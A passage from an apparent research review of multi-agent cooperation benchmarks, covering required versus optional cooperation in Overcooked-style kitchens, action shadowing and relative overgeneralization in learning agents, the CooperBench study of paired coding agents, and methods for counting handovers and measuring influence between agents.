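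A kitchen with RC isn't necessarily a demanding test. When Wang and colleagues compared training methods, they found only small differences in Forced Coordination, which has RC, and Asymmetric Advantages, which doesn't. Even agents trained only by self-play did well in both. According to the study, the cooks in these kitchens share few resources, so there are few strategies to learn. The differences between methods were larger in Bothway Coordination and Blocked Corridor, where the cooks have to interact more often, and when the cooks had to make several kinds of soup. Even where every soup takes two cooks, a high score doesn't show that either could adapt to a partner with unusual habits.

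Cooking also appears in *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), a collection of more than 50 multi-agent games with over 250 test scenarios. Each scenario mixes the agents under test with others they have never met. Seven of the games are kitchens, called Asymmetric, Circuit, Cramped, Crowded, Figure Eight, Forced and Ring. All but Crowded and Figure Eight share their names with the original Overcooked kitchens. If the floor plans match too, only Forced requires cooperation among those five. Crowded and Figure Eight would need separate checks.

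The main score in *Melting Pot 2.0* is the average reward of the agents under test, excluding their unfamiliar partners. In many of its games this separates the two groups' results, but in the cooking games every player receives the same reward for a soup, so an agent that does nothing gets full credit if its partners cook. The useful baseline for these games is the score the partners reach when an idle agent replaces the one under test.

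### Strength and information

In level-based foraging, agents walk around a grid and collect food. Every agent and every food item has a level. Agents standing next to an item can collect it together if their levels add up to at least the item's level, so a level 2 agent can collect a level 2 item alone but needs help with a level 3 item. The default game sets levels at random, so it can mix items that need one agent with items that need two. An agent may earn a good part of the score from items it can collect alone.

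A forced-cooperation setting removes the option of collecting items alone. In the two-player game, it sets every item's level to the sum of the agents' levels, so the solo baseline is zero and each collected item shows that both agents were present. The dependence is of the team kind because both agents have to act on the item at the same time.

An agent can also need a partner for what the partner knows. In Speaker-Listener, another of the Multi-Particle Environments, one agent sees which landmark is the goal but can't move, and the other can move but learns about the goal only through a narrow message channel. The planning definition doesn't fit this task neatly, because a successful solo plan exists (the listener can reach the right landmark), but without the speaker the listener could follow it only by luck. For a task like this, it makes more sense to ask whether one agent can succeed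 reliably, and to measure the solo baseline over many games with different goals.

### Looking for dependence in trained agents

Instead of asking what a task requires, one can train agents on it and see whether they come to depend on each other. Tessera and colleagues did this in 37 scenarios. The "Dec-POMDP" of their title is a cooperative game in which each agent has to act on its own partial view, and they wanted to know whether popular benchmarks really pose the difficulties of such games. They trained agents with two standard algorithms, with and without memory, and asked four questions about the results:

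- Do agents with memory score higher?
- Does one agent's private information help to predict what another does?
- Do the agents' actions at the same moment go together more than their observations explain?
- Does one agent's past help to predict another's next action, beyond what that agent's own past predicts?

For the last three measures, they shuffled every agent's actions within a game, recalculated the measure, and counted a result only if it exceeded the average from the shuffled data.

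Memory improved scores in 16 of the 37 scenarios, and in none of the Overcooked kitchens. Simultaneous actions were linked in all five original kitchens and in nine of the 11 kitchens from Overcooked V2, where agents have partial views. One agent's past helped to predict the other's actions in two of the original kitchens and all 11 of the V2 kitchens. Private information helped in one original kitchen and nine V2 kitchens.

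Cooks in the original kitchens may work together without scoring highly on these tests. The original game shows both cooks the whole kitchen, so a cook who sees an onion on the counter can pick it up without knowing anything about its partner's history. A handover may therefore have little effect on the second and fourth measures, while two cooks who only dodge each other in a corridor could score on the third. Tessera and colleagues also note that their results describe the behaviour the agents learned, not what each environment strictly requires. They made no comparison with a lone agent, so their audit doesn't sort the scenarios into RC and non-RC.

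### Language-model agents and the solo baseline

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for programming agents, includes the solo comparison in its design. It has 652 tasks drawn from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. Each task is to add two features to the same code. In the paired condition, two agents get one feature each and see only their own instructions. They work on separate copies of the code and can message each other at any time. The benchmark then merges their changes, and the pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features. In the solo condition, one agent gets both features.

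The features are compatible, but they tend to affect the same parts of the code. In 77.3% of the tasks, the reference solutions for the two features conflict when combined without changes. A small model repairs trivial clashes, such as differences in formatting, so these don't count as failures.

Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks when working in pairs, roughly half their solo rate. Across all five models tested, pairs did 30% worse on average. The gap was largest on tasks of medium difficulty, as one might expect, since the solo agent usually fails on the hardest tasks too. Messages between the agents substantially reduced merge conflicts but didn't raise the success rate. Khatua and colleagues found that many messages were vague or late, and that agents broke promises and misjudged their partners' plans. Both leading models are now more than a year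 old, so the figures are weak evidence of how well current agents would do.

In terms of ability, these tasks are non-RC, since one agent can add both features. A time limit doesn't make the second agent necessary either. Each agent may take up to 100 actions, and Khatua and colleagues saw no improvement when they raised the limit. The pair may also divide the work differently from how the benchmark assigned it. One agent could send its instructions to the other, which would then do all the work, and this should bring the pair close to the solo rate.

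The gap therefore shows that working in pairs hurt performance, though a lack of cooperative skill may not account for all of it. A solo agent sees both sets of instructions from the start and has nothing to merge, while a pair has to spend effort sharing instructions and combining its work. The benchmark also differs from a kitchen like Counter Circuit, where two cooks who ignore each other still serve soups that count toward a shared total. Programmers who work separately can each write working code and still fail because the two pieces don't fit together.

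## Why do agents trained together fail to learn cooperation they do not need?

An agent that learns by trial and error repeats the actions that led to high scores. If it has a partner, its score also depends on what the partner does, and early in training the partner's actions are usually useless. An action that would work very well with a good partner can therefore score poorly, and the agent may stop trying it before its partner improves.

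### One value for each action

In 2007 Fulda and Ventura, in *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, named this problem action shadowing. They studied teams of Q-learners. A Q-learner keeps a number, Q, for each of its actions, which estimates the reward that the action brings. After each try it moves the estimate some way towards the reward r it has just received:

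Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far. (In games with more than one decision, r also includes an estimate of the rewards still to come.)

The reward depends on the joint action, the combination of what all the agents do. But the agent records it under its own action only, so the estimate becomes an average over whatever the others happened to be doing:

Qᵢ(sᵢ, aᵢ) = Σₐ p(a | aᵢ) Qᵢ(sᵢ, a)

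Here sᵢ is agent i's state, aᵢ is its action, a is a joint action, and p(a | aᵢ) is how often that joint action occurs when agent i chooses aᵢ. The same action can have a high average with one partner and a low one with another.

A joint action is shadowed if the individual action that looks best to an agent, judged by these averages, rules it out and leaves only worse joint actions possible. The shadowing is "maximal" if the joint action ruled out is the best of all. Fulda and Ventura proved that cooperative Q-learners will reach an optimal result if each learns its best policy given what the others do, no maximal shadowing occurs, and only one joint action is best, so the agents can't aim for different ones.

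### The climbing game

The standard example comes from *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998). Two players each choose a, b or c at the same time, and both receive the number in the table.

| | Second player: a | Second player: b | Second player: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player: a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| First player: b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
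| First player: c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is 11, and a player who was already getting it would have no reason to change. But suppose the second player chooses at random, as an untrained agent does. The first player's averages are then:

- a: (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 = −6.33
- b: (−30 + 7 + 6) / 3 = −5.67
- c: (0 + 0 + 5) / 3 = 1.67

The second player's averages against a random partner are −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67, so it also prefers c. Both players choose c and get 5.

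From there they improve one step at a time. While the second player keeps choosing c, the first does better with b, which pays 6. The second then does better by switching to b too, which pays 7. Now neither can gain by changing alone, and a player who tries action a loses 30. Claus and Boutilier's learners followed this path and stayed at 7.

Claus and Boutilier also tested learners that see the partner's action and keep a separate value for each of the nine combinations, and these did little better than learners that ignore the partner's action. Such an agent can know that the reward is 11 if both choose a, but it still has to choose before it knows what the partner will do. It weights the nine values by how often the partner has chosen each action, which gives much the same averages as the simpler learners get.

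The survey *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) defines a shadowed equilibrium by payoffs alone. An equilibrium is shadowed by another joint policy if the worst payoff when one player leaves the equilibrium is lower than the worst payoff when one player leaves the other policy. In the climbing game, a player who leaves the 11-point or the 7-point equilibrium can cause a loss of 30. The worst payoff when one player leaves the 5-point outcome is 0, so that outcome shadows both equilibria.

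### Two cooks and a counter

Shadowing can occur even when the penalty is smaller than 30 points. In a hypothetical version of Counter Circuit, each cook either cooperates, by doing its half of passing onions over the counter, or works alone. Each cook who works alone earns the team 4 points, so two working separately earn 8. Two who cooperate earn 10, but if only one tries to cooperate, the team gets only the other cook's 4 points.

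Suppose the partner completes its half of the handover with probability q and otherwise works alone. The average scores are:

- Cooperate: 10q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + 6q
- Work alone: 4q + 8(1 − q) = 8 − 4q

Cooperating scores higher than working alone only if q, the probability that the partner cooperates, is above 0.4. If q is 0.1, cooperating averages 4.6 and working alone averages 7.6. The agent therefore learns to work alone, which gives its partner even less reason to cooperate. Once both work alone, an agent that tries to cooperate lowers the score from 8 to 4.

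Early in training, a partner that doesn't cooperate may do nothing useful. Cooperating then scores 10q on average and working alone scores 4, so q still has to be above 0.4 for cooperation to score higher. In general, as long as separate cooks don't get in each other's way, the break-even probability is the solo score divided by the cooperative score, so a cook that can score more alone needs a more reliable partner before cooperation is worth trying.

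Two cooks working separately earn twice the solo score, so if cooperation earns more than that, the break-even probability must be below one half. Two cooks who began by cooperating half the time would therefore learn to cooperate, since cooperating would average 7 and working alone 6. In this game, they fail to learn it only if handovers start out much rarer than one half. This seems likely in a real kitchen, where an untrained cook seldom carries an onion to the right counter and its partner seldom picks it up. Making a soup alone also takes a long series of correct moves, but only one cook has to get them right.

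Exploration also makes partners less reliable. If two agents each try a random action 10% of the time, at least one of them does so 19% of the time. Matignon and colleagues warn that agents can react to each other's exploration as if it were a lasting change of policy.

Under Fulda and Ventura's definition of shadowing, working alone shadows cooperation in this kitchen whenever q is below 0.4. Under the 2012 definition it doesn't, because a cook who leaves either equilibrium produces the same 4-point mismatch. If the cooks can also stand idle, working alone shadows cooperation under the 2012 definition too, because a cook who stops cooperating and stands idle leaves the team with 0, while one who stops working alone still leaves it with 4.

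One might expect self-play to teach both halves of a handover together. But the two copies still choose separately. If each cooperates with probability p, the expected score is:

J(p) = 10p² + 8p(1 − p) + 8(1 − p)² = 10p² − 8p + 8

If each agent cooperates with probability p, the expected score is 8 when neither cooperates (p = 0). It falls to 6.4 at p = 0.4, returns to 8 only at p = 0.8, and reaches 10 when both always cooperate (p = 1). A learning method that improves the score in small steps will end up at p = 0 if it starts below p = 0.4.

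### When neither cook can work alone

In a required-cooperation (RC) version of the game, two cooks earn 10 if both cooperate and 0 otherwise. If a cook's partner cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 10q on average and not cooperating earns 0, so cooperating is never the worse choice, however unreliable the partner is. In self-play, where each cook cooperates with probability p, the expected score is 10p², which keeps increasing as p goes from 0 to 1.

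Learning is difficult because rewards are rare. If each cook does its half in one game out of a hundred, both do so in only one out of ten thousand. Until that happens, the agents have nothing to learn from.

Mahlau and colleagues write that good behaviour is difficult to learn in Forced Coordination because the rewards depend so much on the other agent's actions. In their experiments, two simulated cooks who both moved at random earned no reward. In a kitchen that doesn't require cooperation, one cook can earn the first reward by making a soup alone. In Forced Coordination, the cooks can't complete their first soup until both have done their parts, but both are then rewarded for the handover.

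Required cooperation (RC) doesn't always prevent shadowing, though. Cooperation is the safe choice in this version only because a failed attempt isn't penalized. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested a task called Penalized Push-Box, in which agents can succeed only by pushing a box at the same time. They are penalized if they don't push together, so trying is risky. MAPPO, a widely used learning method, scored 0 out of a possible 1.6.

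### How partners pass on the habit

The partners in a training pool usually learned through self-play, so they may already work alone. If they all do, the best response to each of them is also to work alone, which earns 8 points instead of 4 in the constructed kitchen. A larger pool doesn't help if the added partners take different routes or prefer different pots but still never leave an onion on the counter for a teammate. Similarly, the agent that Yu and colleagues trained with onion-soup cooks never learned to help with tomatoes.

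Unskilled partners, such as the beginners in FCP's pool, can strengthen the habit of working alone. Cooperation is worthwhile on average only if at least 40% of the whole pool cooperates. If a third of the pool does nothing useful, 60% of the partners who can cook must cooperate to reach that threshold.

An agent that recognises different kinds of partner needs fewer cooperators. It can cooperate with partners who do their half and work alone when paired with the others. But to learn this, it has to meet some cooperators in training and keep attempting handovers until one succeeds.

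Biswas and colleagues report results that partly fit this account. They paired trained agents with copies of themselves in Counter Circuit and counted constructive interdependences, which are roughly handovers of an object that ends up in a soup.

| Training method | Average score | Constructive interdependences |
|---|---|---|
| FCP | 60 | 0 |
| MEP | 100 | 1.05 |
| HSP | 120 | 1.82 |
| COLE | 120 | 10.23 |

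In Forced Coordination, the same four methods averaged between 16 and 30. The agents could therefore learn handovers when they needed them to make soup, though this doesn't show that an agent trained in one kitchen could pass onions in another.

FCP's zero would be expected if its partners worked alone. COLE is also built on self-play and partner pools, yet it produces a good deal of passing. The way COLE builds its pool might explain the difference, but the comparison doesn't test that. A more direct test would count handovers among the partners in each pool before the final agent starts training.

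### Agents that do nothing

Sometimes one agent learns to do all the work and the other learns to do nothing. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) calls this the "lazy agent" problem. The paper studies teams that receive a single joint reward, where an agent can be rewarded for something its teammate did. *Learning to Coordinate via Multiple Graph Neural Networks* (2021) describes the same problem as a frequent result of each agent learning its own values independently.

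Idleness needs a separate explanation from solo work, because in the constructed kitchen, an idle cook whose partner works alone could raise the score from 4 to 8 by also making soup. Sunehag and colleagues attribute the problem to agents seeing only part of what is happening, but that can't be the reason in the original version of Overcooked, where both cooks see the whole kitchen. Crowding could be the reason there, since if one cook has learned to make soup in a narrow corridor and the other still moves around ineffectively, the team may score more when the second cook keeps still.

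Another possible cause is that effort lowers an agent's own reward. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) built a simplified kitchen in which the team earns 1 point for picking up an onion and 10 for putting it in a pot. Each agent also loses 0.2 from its own reward for moving and 2 for a collision. They trained pairs with independent PPO (IPPO), a method in which each agent adjusts its own policy separately. In all 30 training runs, one agent avoided moving and collected the reward from its partner's work. When agents from different runs were paired, both could be idle, and the score collapsed. FCP also did poorly with new partners in this kitchen, despite using much more computing power.

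A small game in the same study shows why an agent can score higher by idling. Two players each receive 1 point if at least one of them contributes, and a player who contributes loses 0.4 points. If the partner contributes, a player gets 1 point by doing nothing and 0.6 by helping. One contributor is enough, as in a non-RC task, so the other player has a reason to leave the work to its partner.

Because of these private costs, an agent in the simplified kitchen may serve its own interests by staying idle. Standard Overcooked has no such costs, so a cook gains nothing by letting its partner do the work. The 30 out of 30 result is therefore little evidence of how often cooks would become idle in the standard game. Qu and colleagues also saw signs of free-riding in Tag, where two chasers share a reward for catching a runner.

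Their remedy is to train each agent to do well even if its partner's behaviour gets somewhat worse. This discourages idling, because an idle agent earns nothing if its partner stops working. In the constructed kitchen, however, the same training would favour solo work, which still earns 4 points with a useless partner.

### Does the theory apply to today's agents?

Biswas and colleagues blame shadowed equilibria for the lack of cooperation in tasks that do not require it. They cite Fulda and Ventura and the 2012 survey, whose theory mainly covers independent Q-learners. Most agents for zero-shot coordination instead learn by policy gradients, which directly change how likely the agent is to choose each action. An action becomes more likely if it does better than the agent's current average and less likely if it does worse.

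The same problem can arise with this method. If both cooks in the constructed kitchen cooperate with probability 0.1, their average score is 7.3. A cook who cooperates averages 4.6, which is 2.7 lower, so the update makes cooperation even rarer. Fulda and Ventura expected their analysis to extend beyond Q-learning, and this example supports that.

Neural network researchers usually call the problem relative overgeneralization. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as adapting too cautiously to partners whose behaviour is noisy or misaligned. Several studies have tested for it with the climbing game, typically repeated 25 times. A perfect score is then 275, and a pair stuck at the 7-point equilibrium scores 175.

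*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) reports 175 for IPPO in every run. Independent Q-learning averaged 195, so some of its runs must have found the 11-point outcome. Zhao and colleagues got 175 from MAPPO and the related method HAPPO, and 150 from a third method. The policy-gradient methods were no better at avoiding the trap than the Q-learners the theory was written for.

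The penalty game, also from Claus and Boutilier, allows a more precise test. The players again choose a, b or c. They get 10 if both choose a or both choose c, and 2 if both choose b. If one chooses a and the other c, they get k, which is zero or negative. Any other combination gives 0. Against a random partner, a and c each average (10 + k)/3, while b averages 2/3, so the safe action b should look better once k is below −8.

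The results agree with this. At k = 0, MAPPO and the other standard policy-gradient methods in both studies scored 250, the maximum for 25 rounds. At k = −25 and below, they scored 50, which is what a pair gets by choosing b every time. Neither study tested a penalty between 0 and −25, so we can't tell whether the drop in score comes near −8.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a version of MAPPO that ignores worse-than-average results. Agents trained with this version found the best outcome in both games, which is further evidence that worse-than-average results drove the other agents away from that outcome.

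More recent methods still have this problem. *AgentMixer* (2024) reports that nearly all the methods it compared got stuck in the climbing game. One exception was MAT, in which the second agent sees the first agent's choice before choosing. This removes the second agent's uncertainty about what its partner will do, but an agent can't count on seeing a stranger's move in advance. *QSIM* (2026) still uses the climbing game to test whether value-based methods can escape a poor equilibrium.

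### Evidence from larger games

The evidence is weaker in games with many steps. Biswas and colleagues say that training rarely explores cooperative strategies, citing Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018). *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, the paper they cite, studies agents that learn in simulation and then join a group with its own conventions. In one experiment, ten agents moved through simulated traffic. Separate training runs settled on different sides of the road, and agents scored well with their training partners but worse with agents that had learned the other convention.

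Lerer and Peysakhovich also used a Stag Hunt, in which agents have to take a risk to achieve a joint goal. Self-play very rarely found the convention that the test partners followed. They explain this through a convention's "basin of attraction", the set of starting policies from which learning leads to it. In the constructed kitchen, the basin for cooperation consists of the starting points above 0.4. The study shows that self-play with policy gradients can miss a workable convention, but it doesn't compare RC with non-RC tasks or use kitchen tasks.

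Zhao and colleagues tested their optimistic version of MAPPO in six Overcooked kitchens, and it did at least as well as the standard methods in all of them. In the Random3 kitchen, HAPPO learned to leave deliveries to one cook, while the optimistic agents learned to move around in a circle and delivered faster. Zhao and colleagues suggest that relative overgeneralization may have held the other methods back, but they describe this as speculation.

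Random3 appears to be the original code's name for Counter Circuit. If so, the example fits poorly with the idea that shadowing prevents handovers. Two cooks who each carried their own onions would move in a circle, so the better policy may not have involved any more passing than the worse one. Optimism may have helped the agents find a faster way to work separately.

It's also unclear whether the agents that Biswas and colleagues studied could have learned a better strategy. HSP and COLE agents both scored 120 when paired with copies of themselves in Counter Circuit, although the COLE agents had more than five times as many constructive interdependences. When Biswas and colleagues added a reward for such handovers during training, handovers increased but the task score stayed about the same. By Fulda and Ventura's definition, a shadowed outcome must be better than those the agent's chosen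 action allows. If passing and separate work earn the same, the agents may have settled on one of two equally good strategies. Very skilled cooks may still do better by passing, but the results don't show that these agents could have.

Two experiments could separate these explanations. The first would lengthen the walk around the ring, so that a cook working alone scores less, but leave the handover route unchanged. If shadowing is the cause, agents should start passing onions more often as the solo score falls, well before it reaches zero. The second would start training with two cooks who already pass onions reliably and score more that way than by working separately. Shadowing makes cooperation hard to find but gives successful cooperators no reason to stop, so if these cooks went back to working alone, something else would have to be the cause.

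## How can cooperation be measured apart from the score?

Either experiment would need a way to recognise handovers. Biswas and colleagues use a program that searches the recording of a finished game for places where one cook's action made the other's possible.

### Turning a game into statements

A raw recording lists where the cooks stood and what they did at each timestep. Biswas and colleagues translate it into STRIPS, a notation for planning problems that dates from 1971. It resembles the planning notation described earlier, but with true-or-false statements, such as "the counter is empty" or "the soup is ready", in place of variables. Each action a comes with three sets of statements:

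- pre(a), which must be true before an agent can take the action.
- add(a), which the action makes true.
- del(a), which the action makes false.

A function F converts each state of the game into the set of statements that are true in it. For each new game, someone has to write F by hand, along with the three sets for every action. The program can then go through the recording move by move. Both cooks can move in the same timestep, so the program works out each move's effects separately.

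### What counts as a handover

An interdependence is a pair of actions by different agents, in which the first agent (the giver) creates a condition that the second (the receiver) needs later:

add(giver's action) ⊆ pre(receiver's action)

In this invented trace, cook 1 stands by the onions and cook 2 by the pots.

| Time | Move | Needs | Makes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Cook 1 puts onion A on the counter | Cook 1 holds A; counter empty | A on counter; cook 1's hands empty |
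| 9 | Cook 2 picks up A | A on counter; cook 2's hands empty | Cook 2 holds A; counter empty |
| 14 | Cook 2 drops A in the pot | Cook 2 holds A; room in the pot | A in pot; cook 2's hands empty |

The moves at times 5 and 9 form an interdependence, because cook 2 could pick up the onion only because cook 1 had put it there. The moves at times 9 and 14 don't, since cook 2 made both.

Taken literally, the formula would miss this handover, because it requires the receiver's move to need everything the giver's move makes true, and cook 2 doesn't need cook 1's hands to be empty. Biswas and colleagues avoid this problem in their example by listing "onion on counter" as the only effect. Their pseudocode only checks whether any effect of one agent's earlier moves matches a precondition of the other's current move, which is presumably what they intend.

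Some handovers achieve nothing, so the program applies two tests to the object involved.

- An interdependence is goal-reaching if the object's final state is part of the goal. Onion A passes if it ends up in a soup that somebody serves.
- An interdependence is non-looping if the giver never gets the object back in the same state, and the receiver never had it in that state before.

An interdependence that passes both tests is constructive, and any other is non-constructive. Suppose cook 1 puts a second onion, B, on the counter at time 20. Cook 2 picks it up at 24 but puts it back at 27, and cook 1 takes it back at 30. The trace gains two interdependences, one in each direction. Both fail the second test, because cook 1 gave the onion away and got the same raw onion back. They remain non-constructive even if cook 1 then walks round to the pot and cooks it.

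The program first goes through the whole recording to list what the cooks served, then classifies each handover. It therefore counts an onion passed across the counter in the last few seconds, too late for its soup to be served, as non-constructive, even if passing it was sensible.

These rules limit how many constructive interdependences a soup can have. With two cooks, an object can usefully change hands only once in each state. A soup uses three onions and a dish, and the dish can change hands twice, once empty and once full, so passing objects over counters can produce at most five. In Forced Coordination the number should be exactly four, because the three onions and the empty dish have to be passed across and the full dish doesn't need to be passed back.

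This gives a check on the published figures. With human partners, COLE agents averaged 56.875 points in that kitchen, or about 2.84 soups, and 11.375 constructive interdependences, which is exactly four per soup. In self-play they scored 200, or ten soups, but had only 30.43 interdependences instead of 40. The preprint labels the self-play figures "best performing team" while the published version calls them averages, so the score and the count may come from different sets of games. If they come from the same games, the program must have missed some handovers.

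The check also shows that in Forced Coordination, the count adds little information beyond the score. It can add more only where the cooks can choose whether to cooperate.

### Who starts and who responds

When no handover takes place, the count doesn't show whether anyone offered something that the partner didn't accept. Biswas and colleagues also look at triggers, which are actions whose effects could meet a precondition of an action the partner might take. Putting an onion on the counter is a trigger whether or not the other cook picks it up.

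They report the percentage of interdependences that the partner triggers and the percentage of those triggers that the agent leaves unanswered. Strictly, an unanswered trigger isn't an interdependence, because it has no receiver. The symbol for the first percentage also suggests that its denominator is the total number of sub-tasks, not the number of interdependences.

The trigger rate depends on the denominator. Suppose a partner completes 20 sub-tasks, ten of which put an onion on the counter, and the agent picks up two of the ten onions. The trigger rate is 50% as a share of the partner's sub-tasks, but 100% as a share of completed handovers, because the partner started both. The non-acceptance rate is 80%. It is easier to interpret and bears more directly on zero-shot coordination, since it measures how often the agent failed to complete a handover its partner had started.

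The measure still treats every onion on a counter as an offer. A cook may put an onion down to free its hands for a dish and come back for it later. An agent that understands this and leaves the onion alone still gets a higher non-acceptance rate.

Spoken commands are less ambiguous because the person has explicitly asked for something. *Two Many Cooks* (Rosero, Dinh and colleagues, 2021) describes a planned study in which people would give instructions to a partner in the commercial game Overcooked 2. The study would measure communication quality as the share of commands that the partner accepts and carries out, which is also an acceptance rate.

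### When the thing passed is information

Biswas and colleagues use an imagined search-and-rescue task to show that the definitions also apply outside kitchen tasks. A nurse and a firefighter search a burning house for victims whose locations they don't know. Only the nurse can treat victims, and the team earns 10 points for each one treated. Treating a victim with a medical kit takes 20 timesteps, or 100 if the room is on fire.

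In one example, the firefighter finds a victim, which makes the statement "victim's location known" true. The nurse can't head for the victim until that statement is true, so the two actions are an interdependence even though no object passes between the agents. The example assumes that whatever one agent knows, the other knows too. If the firefighter had no way of telling the nurse, the statement would be true for the firefighter and false for the nurse, and a careful mapping would need a separate statement for what each of them knows.

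In another example, the firefighter puts out a fire so that the nurse can work faster, although she could have treated the victim in the burning room anyway. Biswas and colleagues capture this help by listing "fire extinguished" as a precondition of fast treatment only. Useful but unnecessary help, the kind that matters in non-RC tasks, may therefore show up only if whoever wrote the symbols anticipated it.

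The goal-reaching test also has to be interpreted somewhat loosely, because the goal is to treat victims and extinguishing a fire doesn't treat anyone. Biswas and colleagues allow an object's state to include its effects on other objects, so the fire's state would have to record that putting it out helped the nurse treat someone.

The non-looping test gets one kind of case wrong. Suppose a nurse hands her medical kit to a police officer to free her hands, then takes it back later and uses it on a victim. The handover was useful, but the program would count it as a loop because the kit returned to her in the same state. They fix this by adding a label to the kit's state, which can be "unused", "used for treatment" or "passed temporarily". The kit's state is then different when it comes back, so the program no longer counts the handover as a loop.

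This works only if there is a way to decide which temporary handovers should get the label. If all of them get it, a kit passed back and forth for no reason will also be exempt from the non-looping test. Labelling only the useful ones requires a way to identify useful handovers, which is what the non-looping test was meant to provide.

### Counting work and idleness

Other researchers measure how much each member of a team does. Bishop, Burgess and colleagues, in *CHAOPT*, built a test around Overcooked 2 and counted productive chef actions, meaning the steps that go into an order, such as chopping an ingredient, plating it or washing a dish. They also calculated the average number of seconds per productive action, and a "chef role contribution":

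contribution = (P − C) / (P + C)

P is the participant's number of productive actions and C is the partner's. The measure is 0.5 if the participant takes 30 productive actions and the partner takes 10, and 0 if both take the same number.

The measures were tried on nine participants, each paired with a skilled player from the research team, and eight of them were analysed over three levels. The number of productive actions correlated strongly with the score (r = 0.84), as expected, since orders consist of such actions. The contribution measure reflected the kitchen's layout as well as the players' behaviour. In one level, the cooks worked on separate rafts, and participants' contribution rose because they usually stood on the raft with most of the equipment and so had more to do.

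Contribution can't distinguish two cooks who each make their own soups from two who pass onions, since either pair may split the work evenly. The count of interdependences is zero both for an agent that stands still for the whole game and for one that makes half the soups alone. Reporting contribution beside the count would distinguish these two agents.

Idle time is harder to interpret, because a cook may have to wait for an onion, for a soup to finish cooking, or for its partner to get through Blocked Corridor. In *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination*, Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues (2021) showed that the environment affects how people and robots coordinate, and developed a way to search for environments that bring out different behaviours. Biswas and colleagues object to idle time and similar measures partly because these measures depend so much on the layout. But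 their own count also depends on it, since one kitchen requires four handovers per soup and another requires none.

### Tracing influence between agents

One can also test statistically whether one agent's behaviour affects another's, without looking for particular events. *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Barton, Waytowich and colleagues, 2018) does this with convergent cross mapping, a technique from ecology. If predator B reacts to predator A, B's path contains information about A's, so one can partly reconstruct A's positions from B's movements. A counts as influencing B if the reconstruction improves as one uses more of the recording.

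Barton and colleagues applied it to a chase in which three predators hunt faster prey. Two predators following the same prey will move alike even if they ignore each other. So in the test games, the researchers made one predator move like a double pendulum instead of hunting. If the other predators' movements still reflected its path, they must have been reacting to it.

The experiment compared three kinds of predator. "Chasers" headed straight for the prey and ignored one another. "Spring" predators did the same, but simulated springs tied their movements together. The third kind had learned by trial and error with MADDPG, a multi-agent training method. The trained predators scored best, averaging 13.70 on a logarithmic scale, against 4.29 for the spring predators and 1.85 for the chasers. But the pendulum strongly influenced only the spring predators. Its effect on the chasers was indistinguishable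 from zero, and its effect on the trained predators was barely greater.

This is good evidence, from a task not set in a kitchen, that a high team score doesn't require much mutual influence. It is weaker evidence that the trained predators never cooperated, because a predator that had learned to hunt with teammates might reasonably ignore one that had stopped hunting.

Convergent cross mapping could detect cooks making way for each other in a corridor, which involves no handover. But it doesn't measure whether the influence helped, and two cooks who keep blocking each other also influence each other a great deal. *Coordination-driven learning in multi-agent problem spaces (2018)* nonetheless proposes using such a measure as a training signal, so that coordination would no longer have to emerge from the task on its own.

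In *Quantifying Cooperation Between Rule-Based Hanabi Agents Using Information Theory*, Wollstadt, Krüger and Wiebel-Herboth measure cooperation as synergy, the information about a result that two agents' actions provide together but neither provides alone. In 1,000 simulated games of Hanabi, they estimated the synergy that one player's action and the next player's action had about whether the second action scored a point, scored nothing or was an error. Synergy correlated strongly with the average score, at 0.90 when agents played with copies of themselves and 0.99 when the most successful agent played with the others.

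That agreement is reassuring in Hanabi, where points depend heavily on the players' hints. It doesn't show that synergy would separate cooperation from score in a task that one agent can complete alone. Wollstadt and colleagues suggest the measure could be useful in tasks where cooperation may not be necessary, but they didn't test it on one.

Synergy can also give odd results when coordination is very good. In the lever game with ten equal levers, two players who choose at random usually fail, but their synergy is high because neither choice alone predicts whether they match, while the two together determine it. If the players always pull the same lever, they coordinate perfectly, but their synergy is zero because the result never varies and there is no information about it to measure.

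### Asking the players

People can report whether an agent felt like a teammate, which a recording can't show. Bishop and colleagues asked participants to rate team trust, affect, cohesion, collaboration, effectiveness and role clarity on scales from 1 to 7, before and after playing. The ratings averaged 5.69, and only role clarity rose significantly, from 5.02 to 5.89. With nine participants, the study could have detected only large changes.

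Biswas and colleagues argue that questionnaires offer limited insight into how a team worked. Someone who did most of the cooking may still give a polite or unhelpful agent high marks because the score was good. But a person may also dislike working with an agent that accepts every onion, and a handover count would not show this.

### What the handover count gets wrong

Much of the cooperation in a small kitchen consists of not doing things. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues point out that players have to avoid collisions and redundant work, such as both fetching a dish when only one soup is cooking. A cook who sees its partner holding a dish and goes for an onion instead has coordinated well, but has not created a condition that the partner needed. One could write "this square is free" as a statement, so that stepping aside enables the partner's next move, but the square would still fail the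 goal-reaching test because it never becomes part of a soup.

Specific tests can catch some of what the score misses. Knott, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* that average reward is not a reliable measure of an agent's robustness. According to VentureBeat's *Researchers propose using the game Overcooked to benchmark collaborative AI systems*, their tests in Overcooked include checking whether an agent gets out of the way of a partner carrying an ingredient, and whether it picks up and delivers an order after the partner has been idle for a while.

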